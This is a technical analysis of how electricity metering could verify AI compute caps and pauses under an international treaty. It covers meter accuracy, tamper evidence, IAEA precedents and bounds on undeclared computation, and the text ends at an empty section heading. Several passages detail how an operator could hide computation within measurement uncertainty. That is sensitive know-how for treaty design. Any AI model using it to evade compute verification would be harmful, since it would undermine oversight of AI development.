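Revenue-grade meters are accurate enough for billing. The international standard for the more accurate ones, IEC 62053-22, defines classes 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S. The number in each class name is the largest permitted error as a percentage of the reading, under reference conditions and at normal loads. The American standard, ANSI C12.20, has similar classes.

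A meter on a high-voltage connection also needs instrument transformers, which reduce the current and voltage to levels the meter can handle and have accuracy classes of their own. The table gives the error at 10 MW for the meter alone and then with a current transformer and a voltage transformer. The second-to-last column combines the three permitted errors as the square root of the sum of their squares, which assumes they are independent, and the last column adds them. Small timing errors in the transformers would add a little more.

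| Meter class | Transformer class | Meter alone | With transformers, independent errors | With transformers, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1S | 0.2 | ±10 kW | ±30 kW | ±50 kW |
| 0.2S | 0.2 | ±20 kW | ±35 kW | ±60 kW |
| 0.5S | 0.5 | ±50 kW | ±87 kW | ±150 kW |

At one kilowatt per chip, a class 0.2S meter with matching transformers could be wrong by about 35 chips in 10,000. The chips' own energy counters would be much less accurate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a tolerance of 5% for the counter in Nvidia's A100, because Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for it. If every counter were wrong by 5% in the same direction, the error at 10 MW would be 500 kW, the draw of 500 chips. Another drawback is that the operator's own software reads these counters.

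Even an error of 35 kW matters under a strict treaty. It is 0.35% of the load, enough over a year to hide the 1.2 days of training that would take this site to the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold. Measuring for longer averages out random noise but doesn't remove this error, because a meter that reads slightly low in January will probably still do so in December. Comparing hourly or daily figures helps more, because extra work that raises the power by several hundred kilowatts for a day exceeds that day's error, even if it is undetectable in the annual total.

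These errors apply only to measuring electricity. Estimating the number of chips or operations from that measurement adds a larger uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues, for example, studied single A100s and did not extend their calculation to a whole facility.

### Making the reading credible to two rivals

Both studies by Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume that the verifier can trust its meter. In the detection study, the verifier installs and owns the meter and chooses its specification. The operator controls everything behind the meter, including the wiring, but cannot forge the readings. Neither study tests whether two rival states could create these conditions.

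The verifier worries that the operator will alter or bypass the meter, while the operator worries that a foreign device in its electrical room will spy on the site or sabotage it. So a meter built by one side alone would not satisfy the other.

Joint calibration would solve part of this problem. Laboratories from both countries could test each meter and its transformers against reference instruments before installation, and inspectors could repeat the test on site with portable equipment. Each side could also put its own meter on the same cable. If the readings differed by more than the meters' combined error, engineers would have to find out why. Large grid connections often have a main meter and a check meter for the same reason, to help settle billing disputes.

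Both sides would also want to know that the devices contain nothing unexpected. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the data centre's owner open and examine a random sample. This works well if many devices have been altered. If 60 out of 600 rack meters were altered, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. With only six altered meters, the chance falls to about a quarter. A few meters at the substation are easier to protect, because both sides can examine every one.

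After installation, seals have to cover the whole measurement chain, including the transformers, the meter and the wires between them. Designers can aim for tamper-proof equipment, which nobody can alter, or tamper-evident equipment, which shows traces if somebody alters it. Baker and colleagues consider tamper-proofing much harder. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty. That seems reasonable for a power meter, provided inspectors return often enough to find the traces and a broken seal has consequences.

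Cameras can cover the time between inspectors' visits. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to install them at data centres mainly to make sure that declared chips stay there, but cameras in the electrical rooms could also monitor the meters and switches. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras.

Digital signatures protect the data after the meter has recorded it. The meter uses a secret key to sign each reading, along with the time and the meter's serial number, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has changed the record. To avoid arguments over who controls the secret key, the meter could have two signing modules, one from each country. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of a similar key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, and a stolen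 key would be just as damaging here. Signatures also can't show whether the meter was connected to the right cable.

Inspectors can check the cables most easily during construction, before builders fill the trenches and close the walls. They could photograph the wiring and compare it with the declared plans. They could also attend the tests in which engineers disconnect a data centre's power supplies before it opens. If some equipment still has power when every declared source is off, the plans are incomplete. An operator will be much less willing to allow this test once the site is running customers' jobs.

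How the readings leave the building is harder to settle. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the logs on site, with the owner present, so that the meter needs no outside connection. That reassures the operator, but inspectors who come once a month might not discover a one-day violation until four weeks later. A compromise would be a link that sends only hourly totals, while the detailed record stays on site for the next visit.

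### What nuclear safeguards offer as a precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with sealed instruments in buildings it doesn't control. At some reactors, unattended radiation detectors record each batch of used fuel as it leaves the core. The IAEA also uses cameras in tamper-evident housings and metal seals with unique markings. Its staff photograph the markings before a seal is used and compare them with the photographs after it is removed. With a state's consent, some instruments send encrypted data directly to the agency.

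The nearest equivalent to a data centre's power meter is the thermohydraulic power monitor, which the IAEA has used at research reactors. Sensors on the cooling pipes measure the water's flow and change in temperature, and the agency calculates the reactor's power from these measurements. The same calculation would work for the heat check at a data centre. The IAEA's purpose is also similar, since a reactor that runs harder or longer than its operator has declared could be making undeclared plutonium.

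The IAEA also offers a precedent for checks during construction. Under its current rules, states provide design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility, and inspectors visit during construction to compare the building with the plans. Argentina and Brazil, former nuclear rivals, offer a precedent for shared control. In 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' facilities alongside the IAEA.

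The analogy is weaker for interpreting the readings. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. At 25 MW, it can make about eight kilograms in a year, which the IAEA assumes is enough for a state to build a bomb. Computing has no such stable ratio. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used per operation on one A100 and found that it varied by a factor of about 25, depending mainly on the number format.

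The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material within one month to one year, depending on the type, because turning it into a weapon takes time. A data centre could break the strictest proposed limits in a day or two, so periodic visits suit reactors much better than they would suit a meter that enforces those limits.

Gaps in the record are also harder to repair than at a reactor, where inspectors can often measure the fuel after a detector fails and work out what happened. Finished computation leaves no similar material to measure. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iran, where it used some of its cameras to monitor workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran stopped sharing the recordings in 2021 and openly removed 27 cameras in June 2022. Seals and encryption had protected the equipment only against secret tampering. The agency later said it could no longer establish how many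 centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime.

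## Checking a capacity cap: from megawatts to chips

Suppose both sides trust the meter at the 10 MW example site. To check a capacity cap, the verifier still has to turn megawatts into a number of chips. The most chips that can be running is

N_max = P / p_min

where P is the metered power and p_min is the smallest plausible power per running chip, including that chip's share of the facility overhead. If each chip and its overhead could take as little as 1 kW, the site could be running 10,000 chips. If they need at least 2 kW, it can be running no more than 5,000. The division is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing p_min.

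### Three generations of chips at 10 MW

Epoch AI estimates that a server working at full load needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips. Switches and management machines outside the servers multiply the total by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and conversion losses multiply it by another 1.4, a ratio that engineers call power usage effectiveness. The three factors multiply to 2.44, so the AI chips get about 40% of the site's power.

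On these figures, an H100, which Nvidia rates at 700 watts, draws 1.7 kW at the grid connection, so 10 MW can run about 5,900 of them. Koopmanschap and Barten use 1 kW per H100, which gives 10,000. xAI's Colossus data centre falls between the two at 1.5 kW per chip, though not all of its chips are H100s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 MW for the site.

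Newer chips draw more power. Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* rates the B200, from the generation after the H100, at up to 1,000 watts, or 2.4 kW with Epoch AI's overhead. For Rubin, the generation after that, Nvidia gives a whole-site figure of 40,000 chips in a 100 MW data centre with a feature it calls MaxLPS, which works out at 2.5 kW per chip.

| Chip | Power per chip with overhead | Chips at full power in 10 MW | Total speed, 16-bit | Total speed, 8-bit |
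|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.7 kW | 5,900 | 5.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| B200 | 2.4 kW | 4,100 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Rubin | 2.5 kW | 4,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |

The B200 speeds come from a datasheet by Nvidia (2026), which lists two figures for 8-bit work. The table uses the lower one, because the higher applies only to data with a particular pattern of zeros.

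10 MW can power a third fewer Rubin chips than H100s, but the Rubin chips' combined speed is three to six times as high. A verifier who doesn't know which chips are on the site can therefore estimate their number more accurately than their combined speed.

### Overhead, partial load and other equipment

The table assumes that every chip runs at full power with typical overhead. A verifier who wants an upper limit on the number of chips has to work out how much lower the power per chip could be.

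The number of chips a megawatt can run depends on the server as well as the chip. Nvidia rates its eight-chip B200 server at a maximum of about 14.3 kW, or 1.8 kW per chip, excluding outside network equipment and cooling. That is more than Epoch AI's ratio implies, because the ratio comes from a different, rack-sized system. With the eight-chip server, 10 MW runs 3,500 B200s instead of 4,100.

Cooling varies more. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 is the average of two estimates, 1.35 and 1.44, for sites at peak load. Epoch AI also notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by a factor of two. An efficient building in a cool climate might have a factor of 1.1. The factor also changes with the weather, so the same 10 MW can power more chips in winter than in summer.

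Chips often run below their rating too. In an estimate of the world's total AI power demand, Epoch AI says that a chip's rated power is a maximum and its actual draw depends on the work and how busy the chip is. Nvidia describes the B200's 1,000 watts as "configurable", so operators can partly choose the power per chip. Some of the load may also come from ordinary servers and storage with no AI chips.

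The next table applies these changes to a 10 MW site full of Nvidia's B200 servers. In the half-power rows, the chips draw less power but the rest of each server draws as much as before.

| Assumption | B200s running |
|---|---|
| Full power, cooling and losses add 40% | 3,500 |
| Full power, cooling and losses add 10% | 4,500 |
| Chips at half power, cooling and losses add 40% | 4,900 |
| Chips at half power, cooling and losses add 10% | 6,200 |
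| Full power, 40% added, 2 MW goes to ordinary servers | 2,800 |

The highest answer is more than twice the lowest. Without further evidence, the verifier has to use 6,200 and shouldn't subtract 2 MW for ordinary servers on the operator's word alone. Inspectors could confirm that those servers exist and meter them separately. Metering the cooling plant would replace an assumed factor with a measured one. Baker and colleagues note that measuring only the AI chips' power would avoid the complications of other equipment, but that needs sensors inside the servers.

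The agreement also has to define "running". Kimpson and colleagues measured one idle A100, an older Nvidia chip, at between 62.9 and 96.2 watts. At 63 watts each, and ignoring overhead, 10 MW could keep nearly 160,000 such chips switched on. Nobody would build a site like that, but if the cap counts every chip that is switched on, the formula gives a limit too high to be useful. A cap that counted only chips drawing at least half their rated power, for example, would be much easier to check.

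### The case for capping megawatts instead

Because chips are hard to count from a meter reading, drafters might prefer to cap power instead. A rule that no site may draw more than 10 MW is simple to write, and a revenue-grade meter can measure a site's draw to within a fraction of a per cent.

The argument for such a rule is that AI chips need a lot of power, that nobody can supply that much power unseen, and that engineers know how much computing speed they get from each watt. If all three claims are true, a limit on megawatts also limits computing speed, and the verifier does not have to count chips.

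AI chips need disproportionately less power at lower speeds, because a chip's power depends on its clock frequency and on the square of its voltage, and a slower clock allows a lower voltage. Kimpson and colleagues could not vary the voltage in their experiments, but they estimate that varying it across its usual range changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. An operator with plenty of chips could therefore get more computing from 10 MW by running all of them slowly. The gain at a whole site would be smaller, since overhead doesn't shrink in the same way, and the extra chips would be expensive. This possibility weakens the case for a megawatt limit only slightly.

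Whether a state could secretly supply the power depends on the amount. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Residents complained, and the company began removing the extra turbines. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images could also have revealed the turbines, which matters because a foreign verifier usually can't fly a plane over the site.

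Estimates of a site's power use from overhead images are less reliable. Epoch AI's method, which uses the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, put Colossus at between 200 and 500 MW. The published figure of 300 MW is within that range, but at 1.5 kW per chip the range corresponds to 133,000 to 333,000 chips. Small sites may not be recognised. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly assemble even hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over many sites, though not easily.

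Outsiders would probably notice another data centre the size of Colossus, but they could not enforce a 10 MW limit using overhead imagery. This limitation matters less at a declared facility, because the verifier can meter every electricity supply.

The claim that speed per watt is known is the weakest, because it differs even between chips in use at the same time. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt of chip power and Meta's MTIA chip at up to 2.1 × 10¹², both for 16-bit work. At the same power, the Meta chips would be 50% faster.

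Differences in chip efficiency create a political problem as well as a technical one. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China. If Chinese operators have to use less efficient chips, an equal limit in megawatts gives China less computing speed, and Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for a higher limit or for one in FLOP/s.

### A fixed limit after three years

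Chips also improve. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the gain in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. If a fixed number of megawatts allows a speed F₀ today, then after t years it allows

F(t) = F₀ × 1.4ᵗ

and over three years the speed grows by a factor of 1.4³, or 2.7.

With Rubin chips, a 10 MW limit now allows about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, equivalent to 16,000 H100s. Three years later, the same limit would allow 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, equivalent to 44,000 H100s. Running at 40% of top speed, the site would then pass the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 16 hours instead of 43. At the faster growth rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, 60% a year, the limit would allow the equivalent of about 66,000 H100s after three years.

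*A Narrow Path* would prohibit computing above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If drafters had converted this limit to megawatts when the H100 was the leading chip, at one kilowatt per chip, they would have set a cap of 10 MW. A 10 MW site with Rubin chips already exceeds the intended speed by 60%. After three more years of 40% annual growth in speed per watt, the site would run at more than four times the intended speed.

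An agreement could lower the limit every year to compensate, but nobody can be sure of the right rate in advance. If the speed available per megawatt grew by 40% a year, a 10 MW limit would have to fall to 7.1 MW after one year, 5.1 MW after two and 3.6 MW after three to hold the speed constant. Between the H100 and Rubin, about four years apart, the speed available from 10 MW grew by roughly 28% a year for 16-bit work and 56% a year for 8-bit work. This comparison is rough, because the H100 figures use Epoch AI's overhead and the Rubin figures use Nvidia's own. A schedule based on 40% would be too strict for developers who train in 16-bit formats and too lenient for those who train in 8-bit ones.

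It would be better to write the cap in FLOP/s and calculate a megawatt figure for each site from its declared chips. A site's efficiency improves only when new chips arrive, so the figure would stay valid until the operator replaced hardware, and the verifier would then recalculate it. This approach relies on chip registries and physical counts to confirm what is installed, so it loses the main advantage of a megawatt limit, which was that nobody would have to look at the chips.

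### More chips than declared

A meter is more useful for testing a declaration than for estimating the number of chips without one. To test a declaration, the verifier needs the *largest* plausible power per chip to determine whether the declared hardware could draw as much power as the meter records.

Suppose an operator declares 3,500 B200s in Nvidia's servers. At full power, with cooling and losses adding 40%, they draw just under 10 MW. If the meter records 12 MW for several days, the declared equipment cannot account for the last 2 MW, enough for about 700 more B200s. The verifier can then be confident that the declaration is incomplete. The extra load might still come from something harmless, such as new ordinary servers, so inspectors would have to look.

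A lower reading proves much less. If the same site draws 7 MW, the declared chips may be running below full load. But the site could draw another 3 MW without looking suspicious, enough to run about 1,050 undeclared B200s at full power. The test is most sensitive when the declared chips are running at full power. When they are partly idle, the verifier would need to know their hourly workload to test the declaration equally well.

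Electricity meters can't detect chips that are switched off. A site with 3,500 chips running and another 6,500 unplugged in the same racks draws the same power as a site with only the 3,500 running chips. Chips stored in a warehouse don't affect any data centre's reading either. If an operator moves 1,000 B200s elsewhere, the reading falls by almost 3 MW, but it would fall just as far if those chips had stayed and been switched off for lack of work. A rise of 3 MW at another declared site would not prove that the chips had moved there, since the chips now running at that site might have been there all along, switched off.

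If the cap limits only the chips a site may run, unplugged and stored chips don't break it, and the meter can show when they come into use. They are still a risk, because a state that decided to leave the agreement could install them much faster than a factory could make new ones. Limiting each site's transformer capacity as well as its power draw would reduce that risk. A site with 10 MW of transformers and no other supply can't run 10,000 B200s at full power, and large transformers usually take many months to order and install.

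## Checking a compute cap: from energy to operations

To check a compute cap, the verifier has to convert electricity use into a number of operations. An upper limit is easy to work out. At a steady 10 MW, the example site uses 7.8 × 10¹³ joules in 90 days. If its 10,000 H100s ran at top speed throughout, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly one operation per picojoule (pJ, a trillionth of a joule), including the site's overhead.

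The usefulness of this ceiling depends on the cap. The table compares the ceiling with three thresholds in the MIRI draft treaty and with the limit in *A Narrow Path*. It also includes the threshold from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

| Threshold | FLOP | 90-day ceiling as a multiple of it | Time to reach it at top speed |
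|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² | 7,700 | 17 minutes |
| Draft treaty, further training of existing models | 10²³ | 770 | 2.8 hours |
| Draft treaty, Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | 77 | 28 hours |
| Former US reporting rule | 10²⁶ | 0.8 | 117 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 0.08 | 3.2 years |

With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the verifier could stop here, at least for a site working alone, because the site could not have exceeded the cap in ninety days, whatever its chips were doing. The ceiling is too high to rule out a breach of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, so the verifier would then have to find out how much of the site's work was permitted.

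Between these extremes, the answer can depend on the number format. H100s perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the site's ceiling for 8-bit work is about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the site could pass 10²⁶ in two months. Scher and colleagues would count the operations the chips perform or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation then counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two. Developers therefore gain no extra allowance by using shorter numbers, but the verifier has to calculate the ceiling for the fastest format the chips support, unless other evidence shows which format the operator used.

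Another weakness of the ceiling is that it depends only on the number of chips and the length of the period, and an honest site will fall far below it. At 40% of top speed, the example site performs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If the verifier treated the gap between this figure and the ceiling as suspicious, every honest operator would fail the check. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips run at below 1% to around 90% of their top speed, depending on the job, hardware and software.

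A meter should narrow this gap, since chips that do less work generally draw less power. But some operations take more energy than others, so a site that used half as much energy did not necessarily perform half as many operations.

### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

One method that Baker and colleagues propose is to multiply the chips' power at each moment by the number of operations they get from each joule, and add up the results over the period:

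operations = ∫ P(t) × (operations per joule at time t) dt

The verifier would estimate the operations per joule from measurements such as the chips' temperature, the cooling available and how worn the hardware is. Baker and colleagues think the errors could be small for any given workload. But the verifier doesn't know the workload, so the same power record might correspond to different numbers of operations depending on whether the chips were training a model or running one. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of the possible workloads.

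Kimpson and colleagues put numbers on this uncertainty. They describe a chip's power with a simple model:

P(t) = r(t) × F(t) + P₀(t)

Power draw is P = P₀ + rF, where r is the energy per operation, F is the number of operations per second, and P₀ is the overhead power, which does not depend on how fast the chip computes. The verifier can measure only P. Suppose a chip spends 200 watts on computation. At 2 pJ per operation it performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, and at 1 pJ it performs twice as many. If the overhead is the same, the meter reading is the same in both cases.

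The energy per operation comes from the physics of transistors. A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and each switch charges or discharges a small electrical capacitance. The power this takes is αCV²f, where C is the total capacitance of the circuits, α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, then F = Nf, and dividing the power by F gives

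r = α × (C / N) × V²

At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock frequency doubles both the operations per second and the power, so the energy per operation stays the same. In practice, clock frequency still matters indirectly because it affects the voltage.

To measure how much r varies, Kimpson and colleagues had an A100 multiply pairs of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices under 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations. Because that number was always the same, any difference in energy use had to come from a difference in energy per operation.

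| Factor | Why it matters | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | longer numbers need more circuitry | 13.5 |
| Data | transistors use most energy when bits change | 1.88 |
| Memory use | distant memory takes more energy to read | 1.04 |
| Voltage | energy rises with the square of voltage | about 1.5 (estimate) |

Memory use mattered little because matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches. The researchers expect memory use to matter much more in jobs limited by memory speed.

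The most efficient combination used 0.786 pJ per operation and the least efficient used 19.5 pJ. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power between 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Knowing the number format removes most of this uncertainty. For 16-bit operations, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, a factor of two.

A better meter wouldn't reduce the uncertainty in estimating computation from energy use, because different amounts of computation can take exactly the same energy. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter throughout, and the uncertainty remained.

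The parties also have to agree on which operations count. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token covers only those that the training method requires. Chips often recalculate intermediate results because storing them takes too much memory. If they repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations instead of six, and all eight use electricity. The draft treaty refers to "the number of mathematical operations done", which seems to mean the larger count, but drafters should make this explicit. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could limit the ratio between the two counts, so that an operator couldn't excuse high energy use by claiming that it came from recalculation.

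### The hidden-compute bound

The verifier can use the energy record to calculate how much undeclared work was possible, even though it can't calculate the number of operations from the energy. Kimpson and colleagues express this as β, the largest amount of undeclared computation consistent with the record, divided by the most computation the machine could have done in the declared number format over the same period. If β is 0.1, the machine could have done undeclared work equivalent to a tenth of its full capacity without the energy total revealing it.

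The calculation assumes that the operator did the work it declared. A meter can't confirm this, so the verifier would need another method, such as re-execution. Once the declared work is confirmed, the energy and machine time available for undeclared work limit how much of it the operator could have done.

Because the verifier doesn't know the exact energy per operation, any declared job has a range of plausible energy totals. A total above the top of the range is suspicious, but one inside the range is not, even if the declared work actually took less and something else used the difference. The most energy that could go unexplained is the width of the range. Dividing this by the smallest amount of energy an undeclared operation could take gives the energy limit:

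β_energy = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE₀ / (r_hidden × C_max)

In this formula:

- h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up;
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation;
- r_hidden is the lowest energy an undeclared operation could add;
- ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead energy over the period;
- C_max is the machine's capacity, its top speed in the declared format multiplied by the length of the period.

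Undeclared work also has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. This gives the time limit:

β_time = (1 − h) × γ

The factor γ accounts for possible undeclared work in a faster number format. An A100, for example, runs 8-bit integer operations at up to twice the speed of 16-bit ones, so γ is 2 if the declared work is in 16-bit format.

Undeclared work cannot exceed either limit, so β is the smaller of the two. Energy is the tighter limit when the chip has little declared work, and time is the tighter limit when it has a lot. A chip fully occupied with verified work has no time for undeclared work, however much electricity it uses. The worst case for the verifier is the level of declared work at which the two limits are equal.

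### What the A100 measurements gave

To calculate β for an A100, Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the declared work was in 16-bit format and that the verifier had confirmed this. The energy per declared operation was then between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ.

To estimate the overhead, they measured the chip in several idle states and allowed for 5% error in its energy counter, which gave a range 41.2 watts wide. To find the lowest energy for an undeclared operation, they added extra work in steps during a ten-second window and measured the rise in total energy. Each extra 8-bit operation added at least 0.51 pJ.

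The worst case came when declared work took up 42% of the chip's capacity. An A100's top 16-bit speed is 312 trillion operations a second, so

β_energy = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) = 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16

β_time = (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The energy record therefore could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the calculation measures capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip performs 8-bit operations faster.

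The meter is still useful. Without it, the worst case would be 2, for a chip that an operator declared idle but ran at full speed in 8-bit format. The meter rules that out. If a chip has no declared work, only the overhead term remains, and β falls to 0.26. The meter helps least with chips that are partly busy, as most chips in commercial use are.

The figure of 1.16 is conservative in two ways. It is based on Nvidia's published top speeds, and would be 0.91 with the speeds the researchers reached. It also combines the least favourable value of every quantity, although there may be no real job that could reach all of them at once.

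They therefore tried to demonstrate undeclared work that a chip could do without failing the energy test. On another A100, they compared honest ten-second runs with runs that included undeclared work but used about the same energy. The largest amount that passed, narrowly, was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, when declared work took up 22%. The formula gives a limit of 0.72 at that level of declared work, which is more than the researchers could achieve, but less than twice as much.

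The true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16. Even at the lower figure, a meter and a declaration alone would enforce a compute cap poorly, because an operator could declare about a fifth of the chip's capacity and do nearly three times as much computation as declared.

### What would lower the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far β would fall if the verifier knew more or could rule out some kinds of undeclared work. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last two columns apply the A100 results to the 10,000 H100s at the example site, to show how soon undeclared work could reach a threshold. Nobody has shown that the fractions hold for H100s or for a whole site, so these times indicate only the scale.

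| Added condition | β | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier confirms the declared number format | 1.16 | 1 day | 3 months |
| Verifier re-executes the declared work and observes the clock speed | 0.34 | 3 days | 11 months |
| Undeclared work resembles one of two measured transformer configurations | 0.071 | 16 days | 4.5 years |
| Overhead stays in the range for a working chip | 0.059 | 20 days | 5.4 years |

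**Re-execution.** If the verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware, it can measure the energy that work takes instead of allowing for the full range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. Some uncertainty remains because no two machines are identical. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2–3%. They assumed a slightly larger difference, 0.05 pJ per operation, which gives β = 0.34. If the verifier's chips came from a different manufacturer and the difference were 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54.

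The improvement depends on knowing the clock speed the operator's chips ran at. Without it, the two machines could be running at different voltages, and their energy per operation could differ by a factor of about 1.5. That is almost as much uncertainty as re-execution was supposed to remove, so β stays near 1 and the verifier gains very little from paying for a trusted cluster.

No verifier can yet observe the clock speed reliably. Kimpson and colleagues mention three possible approaches. The chip could report its clock speed in a form the verifier can authenticate, the facility could agree to fix the speed, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock's radio emissions. The antenna would best suit an agreement between rivals, because it doesn't require trusting reports from the operator's chips, but nobody has yet demonstrated it for this purpose. Until one of these methods works,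 the figures below 1 in the table are targets for research.

The energy used per undeclared operation depends on the kind of work. The figure of 0.51 pJ comes from multiplying zeros, which has no practical use. For a more realistic figure, the researchers measured an 8-bit version of one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, while it processed real text. Each operation added at least 2.53 pJ in one configuration and at least 3.16 pJ in another. At 2.53 pJ, a given amount of unexplained energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations as at 0.51 pJ, and β falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

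This is the largest improvement in the table and the one that should worry a treaty negotiator most. Re-execution gives the verifier new information, but here the verifier only assumes that the operator's undeclared work would use at least as much energy as these two examples. Kimpson and colleagues say they have not shown this for all useful computation. Measuring many more models and training methods might make the assumption reasonable, but a rival with good engineers would have an incentive to find exceptions.

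They also consider assuming that undeclared work would use a 16-bit format, because nobody could train an advanced model with 8-bit integers. This lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-execution. The assumption is plausible for the A100 but much weaker for newer chips, which also support 8-bit floating-point numbers. DeepSeek used that format for much of DeepSeek-V3's training.

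The 41.2-watt range for overhead includes a cold chip on which no program has started. A chip that is working throughout the period can't be in that state, and excluding it narrows the range to 31.3 watts and lowers β to 0.059. Assuming that the chip works throughout is more modest than the assumption about undeclared work and seems safer, but the verifier must still be right about what the chip was doing.

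About 70% of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead. If a trusted on-site sensor measured the overhead directly, only the measurement error would remain and β would fall to 0.030, but no such sensor exists either.

These improvements could be enough for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. At β = 0.059, undeclared work at the example site would take more than five years to reach 10²⁶, and inspectors or informants might discover it long before then. But even with the best figure in the table, the site could violate the draft treaty's Strict Threshold within three weeks. More frequent reporting wouldn't change this, because β is a fraction of capacity and the possible undeclared work adds up from one period to the next.

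Better algorithms would make the problem harder each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three annually. If the parties lowered a cap of 10²⁶ operations at that rate, it would be about 10²⁵ after two years, and five years of safety at β = 0.059 would shrink to about seven months.

### From one chip to a whole site

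All these figures describe individual A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The formula applies to any chip, but its numbers must be measured for each model. An H100 performs about three times as many 16-bit operations a second as an A100, so the same uncertainty in overhead watts would matter less, but its overhead range may also be wider. Newer chips also support more number formats, which could increase both the range of energy per operation and γ.

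The measurements also came from the chip's own energy counter, which a verifier could not trust. Newer chips can be measured from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used an external probe to record more than 23 hours of current from an H200. The experiment tested whether the chip was doing the kind of work its operator had declared, not how much work it did, and the probe could not have supplied the energy totals that β requires.

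If the meter is further from the chips, uncertainty about the facility overhead also matters. Suppose the verifier of the 10 MW example site could only narrow the power used for cooling and lost in conversion to a range of 500 kW, 5% of the load. That would add 50 watts of uncertainty per chip, more than the 41.2-watt overhead range of the A100.

There is also no formula yet for the bound when thousands of chips share one meter. The chips can differ in declared work, number formats and free time, and the bound depends on how the operator distributes the work among them. The table above multiplies the result for one chip by 10,000, which does not account for this.

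A facility might be easier to check than the single-chip results suggest. The bound uses only total energy, as if a chip could freely change its power and its energy per operation from moment to moment. Real chips can't, and the operator's declared schedule restricts them further. A verifier who modelled these restrictions could probably exclude some workloads that have a plausible energy total but an implausible sequence of readings. Combining power with other measurements, such as heat or radio emissions, might exclude more. Nobody has yet calculated how much these methods would lower β.

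## Checking a pause: switched off, idle, or limited to permitted work

Unlike a cap, which limits how much an operator may do, a pause requires it to stop. At a declared facility, "stop" can mean three things. The operator may have to cut the power to its AI chips. It may be allowed to keep them powered but idle. Or it may have to stop only training, while the same chips go on running existing models for users. The table gives rough readings for the example site with 10,000 H100s.

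| What the pause requires | What still draws power | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chips without power | lighting, security, a few pumps | under 0.1 MW |
| Chips powered but idle | also idle chips, servers, network and some cooling | 2 to 4 MW |
| No training | everything | up to 10 MW |

The first figure is an assumption about an ordinary building. The second adds the 63 to 96 watts that Kimpson and colleagues measured on one idle A100 to between half and all of the 300 watts per chip that the rest of the site uses at full load. The more equipment stays on, the more undeclared work could be taking place at the same meter reading.

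### Chips without power

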